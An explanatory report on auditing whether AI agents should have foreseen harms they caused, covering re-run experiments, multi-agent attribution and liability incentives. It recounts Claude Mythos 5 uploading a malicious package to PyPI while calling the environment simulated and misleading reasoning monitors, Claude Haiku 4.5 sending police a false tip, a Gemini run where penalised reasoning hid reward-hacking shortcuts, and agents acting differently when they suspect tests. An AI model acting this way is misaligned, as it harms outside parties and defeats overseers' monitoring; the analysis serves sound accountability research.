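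The method then generated nearby scenarios with the same movements but a different road surface, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. After it added 20 of these, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, which was just enough to conclude that the car showed evidence of intent. That conclusion was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. In a comparison of three drivers, this car scored 0.86, a cautious one 0.14 and a reckless one 0.53. The method reached no conclusion about the reckless driver even after 100 scenarios.

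A rough calculation for the invented case shows why the nearby scenarios matter. Suppose the records will certainly be destroyed if the agent deletes the directory and will certainly survive if it doesn't. Agency is then 1, and the quotient equals the deletion rate. In the unchanged runs the rate is 0.80, which would count as evidence that the agent intended to destroy the records, even though it had never read about them. In the runs with the notice, the rate is 0.07. The average of the two is 0.43, which is inconclusive. Cano Córdoba suggests that middling scores like this can indicate negligence or recklessness.

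The thesis acknowledges that its method doesn't model what the agent believes. For example, a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 would appear to be speeding on purpose, because it would behave the same way as a car that was.

The full method also needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of every result of every action. The crosswalk model required about 120,000 states. Nobody has such a model of a company server, let alone of the people who might answer an agent's questions. The auditor would also need to know how the agent would act in each state, but a language model's state includes all the text in its context.

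### Harms with several agents

Re-running one agent can be misleading if several contributed to the harm. Suppose the company in the invented case instead has two clean-up agents, A and B, and B usually deletes the directory if A doesn't. In the record, A deleted it and B did nothing. If the auditor removes A, B deletes the directory in 95% of re-runs, so A appears to have made almost no difference.

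Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) designed *HANSARD*, a proposed system for investigating harms of this kind. They call it "attribution laundering" when a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that none of them appears decisive. For an agent or event X, their basic measure is

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm | X suppressed)

The investigator estimates both probabilities by replaying the recorded events many times. The other agents remain free to react, which is why v(A) is only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 in the invented variant. The second measure holds a set of other events, W, at what really happened:

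v_W(X) = P_W(harm) − P_W(harm | X suppressed)

If W contains B's inaction, B can't step in when the investigator removes A. The records then survive, and v_W(A) is 1. A was therefore a cause of the loss, even though B would probably have caused it if A hadn't.

The third measure compares the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v for each agent) / v(all)

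Suppose A would also usually have stepped in for B, so v(B) is 0.05 as well. Then ρ is (1 − 0.10) / 1 = 0.9. A value near 1 indicates that the harm came from the combination. If A had instead needed B's approval for the deletion, removing either one would have prevented the loss, and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

To make replays possible, the system would store the random seed, the model versions and settings, and every tool response. The investigator would search for suitable sets W only up to a stated size, so finding no cause wouldn't clear an agent. Sardianos and colleagues haven't built the system, and they think its largest gap is in knowing when a replay is valid.

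*HANSARD* gives foreseeability some weight in deciding who is accountable, but has no formula for measuring foreseeability. An auditor could remove each agent in turn to find which ones contributed to the harm, then give each of those agents a fact it lacked to see whether it would have behaved differently. The warning may also have reached the wrong agent. If agent A saw the listing with HOLD.txt and agent B deleted the directory, the auditor should test whether B would have stopped if A had passed the listing on.

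### How re-runs go wrong

The auditor may not be able to restore the environment. Stored tool responses cover only the commands the agent originally ran, so they don't help when a re-run opens a new file. *CausalFlow* has a model predict the results of steps it can't execute, but in an audit the finding might then depend on that model's guess. In the invented case, an agent that inspects the dummy files in the rebuilt directory may delete them because it finds nothing of value in them. Errors that don't appear in the original record, or unchanged commands that return different results, are signs of a poor restoration. Developers could avoid many of these problems by saving a snapshot of the environment before any irreversible action.

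If the invented agent deleted the directory in only 1 of 30 unchanged runs, the original deletion might have been a rare event, or the provider might have updated the model since. To check for an update, the auditor can compare the model's choices at several earlier steps with the original ones, as when questioning the agent. For models that providers update without notice, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim if nobody can estimate the effect reliably. An auditor who has only a later version of the model can still use it as a reference model.

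Rare actions are hard to study even with the right model. If the agent deletes the directory 3% of the time, 40% of batches of 30 runs will contain no deletions. An auditor would need about 100 runs without a deletion to show with 95% confidence that a change had brought the rate below 3%. CHIVE avoids this problem by investigating only behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, but an auditor can't choose how often the harm occurs.

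Some edits change more than one thing. Karvonen and colleagues' checks removed about 10% of their edits for this reason, and about another 10% because the effect didn't recur when a separate agent made the same change from a description. In the invented case, inserting the notice also means inserting a command to open the file, which the agent never chose to run. The neutral text should therefore also appear as the result of opening another file. The auditor can also insert a notice about a different directory, or one stating that the legal order ended last year. If the agent still keeps the directory, it may be reacting to legal language in general.

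An edit can also make the agent suspect a test and act more carefully than it would in real work. This is more likely if the new text has no apparent source or fits the auditor's theory too well. The auditor should use the real notice, put it where a tool's output would normally appear, and check the agent's reasoning for references to testing. If the neutral text also sharply reduces deletions, suspicion is one possible explanation. But the agent may suspect a test without writing it down, and Karvonen and colleagues cite such unspoken awareness as an example of a cause that no clean experiment can isolate.

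### Changed actions and changed foresight

The agent's behavior can change without a change in what it foresees. If the notice in the invented case includes the words "do not delete", the agent may obey without expecting anyone to need the records. The auditor could instead insert a version that states the facts but gives no instruction. An agent can also foresee the harm and delete the records anyway, so a steady deletion rate doesn't prove that its expectations stayed the same.

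The auditor should therefore measure predictions as well as actions, but in separate runs. Asking the agent what could go wrong cut the invented deletions from 24 to 8, so a run that includes the question doesn't show what the agent would have done without it.

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour also has theoretical limits. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect, chooses whatever that model predicts will work best, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in a familiar setting. They prove that even then, observers may be unable to tell what the agent would do in a new setting.

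Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Among ordinary patients, treatment 0 works for 40% and treatment 1 for 60%. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two internal models fit everything the observers have seen. Under the first, treatment 0 would work for 20% of the new patients and treatment 1 for 80%, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Under the second, treatment 0 would work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%, so it would choose treatment 0. The observers can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has.

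Observers can narrow this down a little. The advantage that the AI expects from treatment 1 over treatment 0 must be at least

P₁(z and success) + P₀(z and failure) − 1

Here z is the blood pressure the drug produces, and P₁ and P₀ are probabilities for ordinary patients on each treatment. The minimum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and a similar calculation gives a maximum of 0.8, so the agent could prefer either treatment. If its predictions about ordinary patients may be slightly wrong, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. Observing the agent in several settings can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

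A re-run avoids part of this problem because the auditor can put the agent in the new situation and see what it does. The agent's beliefs about harm are harder to establish. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harmful to a patient who would have done better under the alternative. In their example, the AI could believe that treatment 1 harms nobody in this sense, or that it harms up to 40% of ordinary patients. Both beliefs fit the same success rates because no patient receives both treatments.

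These results assume an agent that always chooses the best option according to a consistent model. A language-model agent may have no such model, so inferring its beliefs from its actions is even riskier. In the invented case, the auditor can report that the agent would probably have kept the directory if it had read the notice. The auditor would also need the agent's predictions from separate runs to report that the agent would have foreseen the loss.

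## Combining the tests into a finding

The tests give an auditor a list of facts, some counts of warnings and some counts of deletions. An auditor who knows the outcome could probably argue from these to whichever finding seemed right, so it is safer to decide beforehand which finding each pattern of results would support. Nobody has tested the following procedure on a real incident from start to finish.

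### The order of work

1. Save the action record, the exact input the model received at each step, the model's version and settings, and a snapshot of the environment.
2. Write down the decision point, the harm, the thresholds and the results that would support each finding.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the outcome prepare the record up to the decision point and choose the harmless cases.
4. Search the agent's earlier reasoning for signs that it expected or suspected the harm.
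5. Carry out the information check.
6. Run the reference models, and give the same material to people who don't know the outcome.
7. Re-run the agent with and without the facts it lacked.
8. Question fresh copies of the agent about anything still unexplained.
9. Have people compare the results with the rules from step 2 and decide.

Step 3 comes early because people can't forget an outcome on demand once they know it. Steps 4 and 5 take little work and can make the later steps unnecessary. If the agent wrote that it expected the harm, the finding is actual foresight. If the crucial fact was unavailable and the agent had no reason to look for it, no later test can show that it should have known.

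The auditor questions the agent near the end because its answers are only leads, and hearing a fluent explanation first may influence how the auditor interprets everything else.

### What each pattern supports

The table applies only when the reasoning contains no sign of foresight or suspicion. A model counts as foreseeing the harm if it meets the rule used in the reference-model test.

| Information | Who foresees the harm | Agent's behaviour when given the missing facts | Finding |
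|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable, with no reason to look | Anyone or no one | Not needed | The agent could not have known |
| Available | Only a far stronger model | Usually stops | Predictable with better technology, but not shown that the agent should have predicted it |
| Available | Peers, or fresh copies of the agent's own model | Usually stops | The agent should have known |
| Cheap to get, with a visible reason to look | Few or no peers | Usually stops | The agent should have checked, and so should have known |
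| Available | Peers | Still acts | The agent should have known, but ignorance did not cause the harm |
| Available, with no clear reason to look | No model or person | Usually stops | Not shown to be foreseeable |
| Any | The tests conflict | The tests conflict | None until the auditor explains the conflict |

If a far stronger model foresees the harm when tested, and that model was available when the harm occurred, the deployers may have chosen an agent that wasn't good enough for the job.

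The fourth pattern needs separate treatment because noticing a reason to check is easier than predicting a harm. A driver can be careless to go round a closed level-crossing gate without knowing what is behind it. But because this pattern could otherwise cover every file the agent didn't open, the auditor has to establish that the reason to check was visible and that checking would have revealed the fact.

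If the agent still acts when given the facts, the auditor should add to the finding that telling it more would probably not have prevented the harm.

### When the tests conflict

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 produced conflicting results about four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The investigators read the models' reasoning, asked follow-up questions, re-ran the models on edited records and used tools that interpret internal activity. Several of these tests resemble those in a foreseeability audit, although the investigators were trying to explain why the models acted as they did, not judge whether the models should have known better.

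In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

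Part of the reason was a test with fresh copies of Mythos 5. When the copies saw the results of the model's commands one at a time, they judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made this judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. By the rules in the table, this points to "should have known", because the agent's own model could recognise the evidence. An auditor would also need to know how often fresh copies mistake simulated results for real ones.

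The re-runs were harder to interpret because two additions to the prompt had different results. Just before the model committed to the upload, the investigators added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the action in about 45% of runs, which suggests an agent that acts even when it has the facts. When the investigators added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

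An agent may "still act" after a hint but stop after a plain statement, so the auditor should test more than one strength of evidence and base the finding on the version the agent could have obtained. In the invented case, that is the actual text of HOLD.txt, however clear or vague it was.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns. An auditor who inserts a fact just before the harmful action may therefore overestimate how much difference it would have made earlier.

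Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure about re-runs, partly because a model that starts from a record of its own misbehaviour may simply continue misbehaving. There is a good case for reversing this order in a foreseeability audit, because the agent's account of what it believed is often what is in dispute. Mythos 5's account also changed with the circumstances. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the investigators described the question as private.

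The agent's reasoning can also mislead other models. Anthropic found that the monitors it uses to review reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. If a reference model foresees the harm only when the auditor withholds the agent's reasoning, that reasoning may have misled the reference model too.

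An auditor with conflicting results should first look for a fault in one of the tests, such as outcome leakage or a badly restored environment, and then consider whether the tests measure different things. For example, a model may identify a danger but still not act on it. If neither explains the conflict, the auditor should publish all the results without a finding. The auditor should not take a majority vote, because tests that use related models may all be wrong for the same reason.

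### The verdict on the invented case

The invented agent never mentions HOLD.txt in its reasoning, so the auditor has to rely on the other tests. The file's name was in the agent's context, and reading it would have cost about a cent.

The estimated probability of loss was 2%, below the auditor's threshold of 5%, so the listing alone did not make the invented loss predictable. But 2% is 200 times the ordinary rate for such deletions. With an average loss of $5,000, the expected loss was $100, which easily justified a one-cent check. The check would have revealed the notice, and the invented agent deleted the directory in 2 of 30 re-runs when it saw the notice, compared with 24 of 30 when it did not.

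The result supports "should have known" because the invented agent had a visible reason to open the file, could have opened it with almost no effort, and would then have learned about the legal order. The finding is stronger for deleting files somebody needed than for losing them permanently, because the agent had less reason to know that no other copy existed.

The peer model's result counts against this verdict, because the model named the loss hardly more often on the invented record than for harmless deletions. Only the stronger models clearly predicted the loss. An auditor who asked only whether an agent of this ability could have predicted it would have to conclude that the tests didn't show this.

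But the verdict depends on the failure to check, which should be judged against what a competent administrator would do, not against another model with the same weakness. The auditor should ask administrators who don't know the outcome whether they would have opened the file. If most of them wouldn't have, the auditor should drop the verdict. The invented agent's hesitation when asked what could go wrong adds a little support, but the auditor has no comparable figures for harmless deletions.

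Actual foresight and wilful blindness both remain unproved. Nothing in the invented record shows that the agent expected the loss, and an unopened file is not evidence that it suspected a problem or deliberately avoided looking.

Changing one fact at a time shows which parts of the verdict carry the weight.

If the invented directory had never contained HOLD.txt and the order was in a filing cabinet, the probability of loss would be the ordinary 0.01%. At the same average loss of $5,000, the expected loss would be 50 cents. Asking the operator would cost $20, and reading all 400 files in the listing would cost $4, though none of them would mention the order. The verdict would then be "could not have known". If the reference model still named the loss in 16 of 20 runs, the auditor should suspect leakage.

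**An unreadable file.** Suppose the invented agent could see the name HOLD.txt but had no permission to open the file. It could still have asked the operator for $20. Let q be the chance that the operator would have checked the file or known about the order. Asking was worthwhile if

q × $100 > $20

which means that q had to be more than 20%. If the operator could open the file and usually answered such questions carefully, the agent should have asked, and "should have known" survives in a weaker form. If the operator would just have replied "yes, delete it", asking would have achieved nothing and the knowledge was out of reach. The auditor shouldn't rely on the operator's own recollection of what they would have replied, because the operator now knows about the loss. Replies to similar questions before the incident are better evidence. The auditor should also redo the re-runs with a realistic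 reply from the operator in place of the notice.

Suppose the reference model named the loss for 15 of the 20 harmless deletions instead of 6. Its 16 warnings in 20 runs on the invented record would then be almost uninformative, because a warning would multiply the odds of loss by only 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. The 95% intervals for the two warning rates, 58–92% and 53–89%, would overlap almost completely. The 2% estimate would also be doubtful if it came from the same model.

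The file would still have been quick to read, and the notice would still have stopped the invented agent. But the auditor would have no good evidence that the name HOLD.txt deserved more attention than the other 399 names. The finding drops to "not shown to be foreseeable" unless people who don't know the outcome pick the file out. The auditor should also look at the 15 harmless directories. If most of them contained similar files, the model was responding to a real clue, but one that usually doesn't signal harm.

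### Measuring the error of the whole audit

The error rates of individual tests don't show how often the final verdict is right. If two tests each raise false alarms in 30% of cases and an auditor requires both to agree, the combined false alarm rate would be 9% with independent errors. It could be as high as 30% if both tests use models with the same blind spots. The only way to find the actual rate is to run the whole audit on cases with known answers.

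An auditor can create such cases by planting incidents on a test server. In one version, an agent causes a harm after coming across a clue that a careful reader could have used. The other version is identical except that the clue is missing. On a copy of the invented server, the clue could be HOLD.txt. The audit should report a foreseeable harm in the first version and not in the second. The people running the audit shouldn't know which version they have. Ideally, they also shouldn't know that the incident was planted.

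The audit also needs harmless controls, but the planted harms with no clue give a closer measure of how often it blames an agent unfairly. Audits begin after a harm, so the agents at risk of an unfair verdict are those that caused harm without any usable warning.

These estimates need a reasonable number of cases. For a 95% margin of error e around a rate p, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

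Measuring an 80% detection rate to within 10 points takes about 62 planted incidents with a clue, and measuring a 30% false-alarm rate to the same precision takes about 81 planted incidents without one.

Planted incidents may also differ from real ones in ways the agent can detect. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems. A planted incident based on an old server log would probably be more convincing than one written from scratch.

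Somebody also has to decide whether each clue was really good enough, and the person who planted it is a poor judge. Independent human raters should read the record up to the decision point, without the outcome, and decide separately whether a careful agent should have foreseen the harm or checked. Their agreement needs a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is a common one:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

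Suppose two raters agree on 80% of cases, and each calls 20% of them foreseeable. If they answered at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of cases. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, so their agreement is much weaker than 80% suggests. If raters can't agree on the planted cases, the audit has no clear standard to meet, and the auditor should probably use a narrower description of the harm before blaming the models.

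People should also check a sample of the model-graded answers. Anthropic relied heavily on model graders in its assessment, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. A grader that is equally lenient in every condition can still show that a notice reduces deletions, but it would give the wrong detection rate because that is an absolute figure.

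Outside investigators offer a further check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* appeared alongside an independent report in October 2026. The assessment concerned tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Comparing two investigations of the same records can show whether a conclusion depends on who draws it, but the investigations are less independent if one party chooses which records the other sees.

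When foreseeable harms are rare, most of an audit's accusations can be wrong even if its error rates are respectable. Suppose an audit method detects 80% of foreseeable harms and raises false alarms for 30% of the others, and only 1 in 10 of the harms it examines was foreseeable. The table shows the expected results of 100 audits.

| | Audit reports "foreseeable" | Audit does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
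| Truly foreseeable | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not foreseeable | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 35 positive findings are correct, or about 23%. The negative findings are much more reliable, with 63 of 65 correct.

Better detection would barely help, because even if the audit caught every foreseeable harm, only 10 of 37 positive findings (27%) would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 5% without changing detection would raise the share of correct positive findings to 64%. The share of harms that are foreseeable matters just as much. If it were half instead of a tenth, 73% of the original audit's positive findings would be correct.

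Nobody knows the real share for AI agents, and it depends on how companies choose incidents for audit. A company that audits every lost file will have a lower share than one that audits only cases where somebody has already found a warning. The auditor in the invented case should therefore publish the audit's error rates with the verdict, along with the chance that the verdict is right if the share is, for example, 10%, 30% or 50%.

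### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, Anthropic had tasked the model with "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com and filled in the tip form. The police later found the tip marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

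The main source is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Outsiders can therefore carry out only some steps of a foreseeability audit.

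| Step | What outsiders can do | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Place it just before the model submitted the form | The sequence of steps leading up to it |
| Harm | Describe it as a false statement about a real crime reaching the police | Nothing essential |
| Signs of foresight | Very little | The model's full reasoning |
| Information check | Examine the reported instructions, page and tip | The model's exact input |
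| Reference models | Run a rough test on a reconstructed page | The exact input and records of harmless runs |
| Re-runs | Run Haiku 4.5 on a copy of the form | The original software, settings and earlier steps |

The spam filter doesn't affect the description of the harm, because the model could not have counted on it and the risk was the same whether or not a detective read the tip.

The information check establishes the most. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, describes the page as referring to an unsolved homicide and containing a police tip form. Those facts were in the model's context, as was the tip itself, in which the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page contained no description of a perpetrator, and the model had seen nobody, so it could have known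 the statement was false without opening another file or asking anyone.

The instructions are more favourable to the model. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general, so the model might reasonably have concluded that some were allowed. But permission to use a search box doesn't make it harmless to submit a false statement to a murder tip line.

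The most important missing fact is whether the model had reason to believe the form was live. If its input described the pages as copies, that would count strongly in its favour. If it described them as real websites, the false statement was almost certain to reach somebody, and leaving the form unsent would have meant losing only one example task.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". If so, the model lacked actual foresight, but it could still have had constructive knowledge. Anthropic also attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence seems to fit this case poorly, because the instructions did not forbid form submissions and the model had no obvious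 restriction to work around.

Outsiders could learn something from a rough reference-model test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 places it in the "small, fast model class", so the comparable models would be other small ones from around late 2025. The best model deployed in July 2026 would show what was foreseeable with the technology of the day. If the tester used the versions from that time and turned off web search, none of these models could already know about the tip. But whoever reconstructed the page would know the outcome, and might make the murder or the word "police" more prominent than in the original input.

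An outsider re-running the task should use a copy of the page with a form that sends nothing, since a test on the real site could produce another false tip. One group of runs could use the reported instructions unchanged, a second could add a statement that the form goes to detectives, and a third could add a neutral sentence of the same length. If Haiku 4.5 stopped only when told where the form went, that would suggest it hadn't made the connection by itself. The result would apply to the reconstruction, and the original run might have differed in important ways.

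Anthropic could do much better. According to Novaknown, it found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, so it has at least some of the action record. The same test sent the model to other random pages, and those runs could supply the harmless cases. An auditor with that access could check whether the model usually submitted forms without considering who would receive them, or whether it had refrained from submitting other sensitive forms.

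The public evidence leans towards "should have known", because the model could see both the falsehood and the police form. That evidence isn't enough for a finding, because outsiders can't tell whether the model had reason to think the form was inactive, and a reconstruction can't show what the model's peers would have foreseen from the original input. A finding of actual foresight or wilful blindness would require access to the model's reasoning before it submitted the form.

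## How the audit changes what agents and developers look for

Suppose auditors could find against an agent only if the action record showed that it expected the harm. In the invented case, an agent that wrote "these snapshots may be under a legal hold" and then deleted them would get the worst finding, while an agent that deleted them with the same expectation but wrote only about disk space would get none. A developer could therefore improve its audit results by building an agent that writes less about risk, or one that opens fewer files and so learns less about the harm it might cause.

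The "should have known" finding is meant to remove any advantage an agent gets from not reading a file. If HOLD.txt took little effort to open and its name gave a reason to open it, the invented agent gains nothing by leaving it closed.

This works only in part, because the finding depends on the agent having had a visible reason to look. If the invented agent had deleted the directory without listing it first, the name HOLD.txt would never have entered its context, and the auditor might have cleared the agent. To prevent this, the auditor can treat a few routine checks, such as listing a directory before deleting it, as always required. An agent also still benefits from writing less, because actual foresight is a more serious finding than constructive knowledge.

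Because an agent has no reputation or money to lose, audit results change its behaviour only if somebody trains it on them or uses them to choose between versions. Choosing can do as much damage as training. A company that tests ten versions and deploys the one with the fewest findings of actual foresight may just get the version that writes least about danger.

### When ignorance is cheaper

Developers do have money to lose. Suppose the developer of the invented agent is deciding whether to test it for a habit of deleting directories that contain warning files. The test costs c, and the chance that the agent has the habit is p. Fixing the habit costs f, and R is the damages the developer would still have to pay afterwards. Without a fix, the habit would cause damage of L, and d is the chance that an untested developer would have to pay because it should have known. Testing is cheaper if

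c + p(f + R) < p × d × L

If only actual knowledge counts, d is zero and testing never pays. Suppose instead that d is above zero, c is $50,000, p is 20%, f is $100,000, L is $1 million, and the fix works completely, so R is zero. On average, testing then costs the hypothetical developer $70,000 and not testing costs $200,000 × d, so the developer should test if d is above 35%.

An audit that detects 80% of the foreseeable harms it examines is more than enough to make testing the cheaper choice, provided auditors examine every harm. If they examine only a quarter, d falls to 20%, and not testing becomes cheaper again.

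Incomplete fixes make this worse. If the fix removes only half of the damage and the developer must pay for all the remaining damage because it knows about the danger, R is $500,000. Testing then costs $170,000 and is worthwhile only if d is above 85%. So a "should have known" standard can still leave the developer in this example better off not looking, especially if it expects to find something it can't fully repair.

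### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a training penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for this run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them:

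- Wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline.

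If the 26% rise applied to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. That drop is much smaller than 61%, so the remaining mentions may have been briefer or vaguer. Some of the lost wording may also have come from cases where the model considered a shortcut and rejected it. Either way, an auditor who relied on the reasoning would have seen fewer signs of shortcuts even though they had probably become more common.

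The same thing could happen if a developer trained an agent on audit results. A finding of actual foresight depends heavily on what the agent wrote, so penalising that finding also penalises the writing. The agent might learn to delete the records without mentioning the legal hold, and later audits would then find constructive knowledge at most. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any other current model on the CoTControl benchmark. Such a model could presumably learn to leave out the incriminating parts more easily.

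But one small run doesn't show how large the effect would be in a production model, and taking shortcuts in training tasks differs from harming other people. The figures also can't show whether the model still represented the shortcuts internally when it stopped mentioning them, and they don't show that all training on harmful incidents is dangerous. The comparison run gives some reason to think a developer can penalise the deletion itself without the same loss, as long as whatever assigns the penalty never sees the reasoning. Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

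### A system's own warnings as evidence

Developers also decide what their systems record about risk. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that courts should use such records to establish what the developer should have known. They propose treating an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, without making the system a legal person. Its goals would be evidence of those people's intent, its predictions of what they could foresee, and its safety design of their care.

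Mukherjee and Chang begin their argument about foresight with product liability cases in which courts used manufacturers' internal documents. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. (1981), a California court relied on Ford's cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about risks in the Pinto's fuel system. Mukherjee and Chang regard an AI system's logged warnings and risk scores as the modern equivalent. A developer whose system predicted a harm can't credibly claim that nobody could have predicted it. The scores could also supply the probability and size of the loss for the Hand formula.

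Suppose that in the invented case a safety filter had given the deletion command a high risk score at step 22, but the company had set the filter to log such scores without stopping the command. The score would be good evidence against whoever chose that setting, because it was a warning before the harm. The evidence would be much weaker if the filter gave similar scores to a third of harmless deletions.

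Mukherjee and Chang also want to count the knowledge that a model absorbs from its training data, though they leave the limits of this to the courts. This part of the proposal is harder to accept, because Tang and colleagues' knowledge test showed that nearly every model recognises nearly every familiar risk in the abstract. Almost every developer would therefore have constructive knowledge of almost every familiar risk. In the invented case, the developer would be charged with knowing that "hold" can refer to a legal order, which is true but does little to establish what the developer should have done.

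A rule about logs gives developers an obvious reason to keep fewer of them. The best legal answer is The T.J. Hooper, in which the owner of tugs without working radios lost, and Judge Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. Mukherjee and Chang think an AI developer that ignores its logs is in a weaker position than the tug owner, who had merely failed to acquire the means of knowing. A developer that switches its logs off puts itself in the tug owner's position.

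They also cite the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, which charges sellers with knowledge of whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Under that principle, a seller who skips the test can't use ignorance as a defence. Mukherjee and Chang note that documented compliance with a recognised risk-management framework could be powerful evidence that a developer took care.

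The comparison with radios applies to saving an agent's exact inputs, which a company can easily do today, just as a tug owner could buy a working receiver in 1932. It doesn't apply to a complete foreseeability audit, which isn't yet available because nobody has tried one, so a company isn't lagging if it doesn't run one.

### The foreseeability paradox

Rane calls the underlying problem the foreseeability paradox. Ordinary people can't reliably predict harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Developers could discover much of this behaviour with enough time and money, but they have the least incentive to investigate and publish what they find.

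One of Rane's examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk. Human drivers know that people do this. The car had learned from data instead of explicit rules, so even its programmers had to test it to find out what it had learned about pedestrians, and the pedestrian had no way to find out.

Rane proposes four presumptions, two for regulators and two for courts. Regulators should presume that people will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI systems, and that developers need incentives to test for safety and share the results. Courts should presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not be used where its decisions could well harm people. A developer could rebut the presumptions with evidence such as:

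- published analyses of the model's behaviour, including how it fails
- tests by independent parties on a representative sample of real uses
- data and code that let others verify the tests
- a new review whenever somebody wants to use the model for a different purpose

This resembles res ipsa loquitur, a doctrine under which the defendant has to explain an accident caused by something under its control. The presumptions would change the right variable in the formula for the invented developer by raising d, the chance of having to pay without having tested.

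Rane argues that erratic behaviour is itself foreseeable, which answers defendants who might say they couldn't have foreseen a harm because AI is presumed to be unpredictable. Abungu's argument about design choices supports a similar conclusion. Both arguments establish only that some harm was foreseeable, so an auditor still needs to examine whether the particular harm was.

A bigger difficulty is that companies can disclose dangers instead of fixing them. Rane suggests that a self-driving car company might share its test data because doing so would make accidents more foreseeable to others and the company less responsible for them. A company could then disclose a known danger, leave it unfixed and cite the disclosure after an accident, even though pedestrians are unlikely to have read it.

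Rane also overstates how little developers publish, claiming that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no testing of how their systems could go wrong. Google's report includes independent safety testing, an alignment assessment and a section on cheating and overreach. Still, Google decides what to test and what to publish, and the incentive Rane describes could influence both decisions.

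### Agents that ask too often

If auditors punish only missed warnings, developers can protect themselves by making agents warn or ask before every action. Models already tend to report hazards that aren't there, as they did in *SafetyALFRED*'s household scenes. *SafetyALFRED* didn't measure how often models refused a task or asked for permission, but an agent that stopped for every hazard it reported would stop constantly.

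Suppose the company in the invented case runs 10,000 clean-ups, one of which would destroy something worth the average $5,000. Asking the operator before every clean-up, at $20 a question, would cost $200,000, or 40 times the loss it could prevent.

Checking the directories first is much cheaper. If listing a directory costs one cent, the hypothetical agent could list all 10,000 for $100. Suppose it finds a suspicious file in 200 of them and opens those files for another $2. If it still has serious doubts about 10, it asks the operator about each one, for $200 in total. The whole process costs $302, which is worth spending if these checks prevent more than about 6% of the expected loss.

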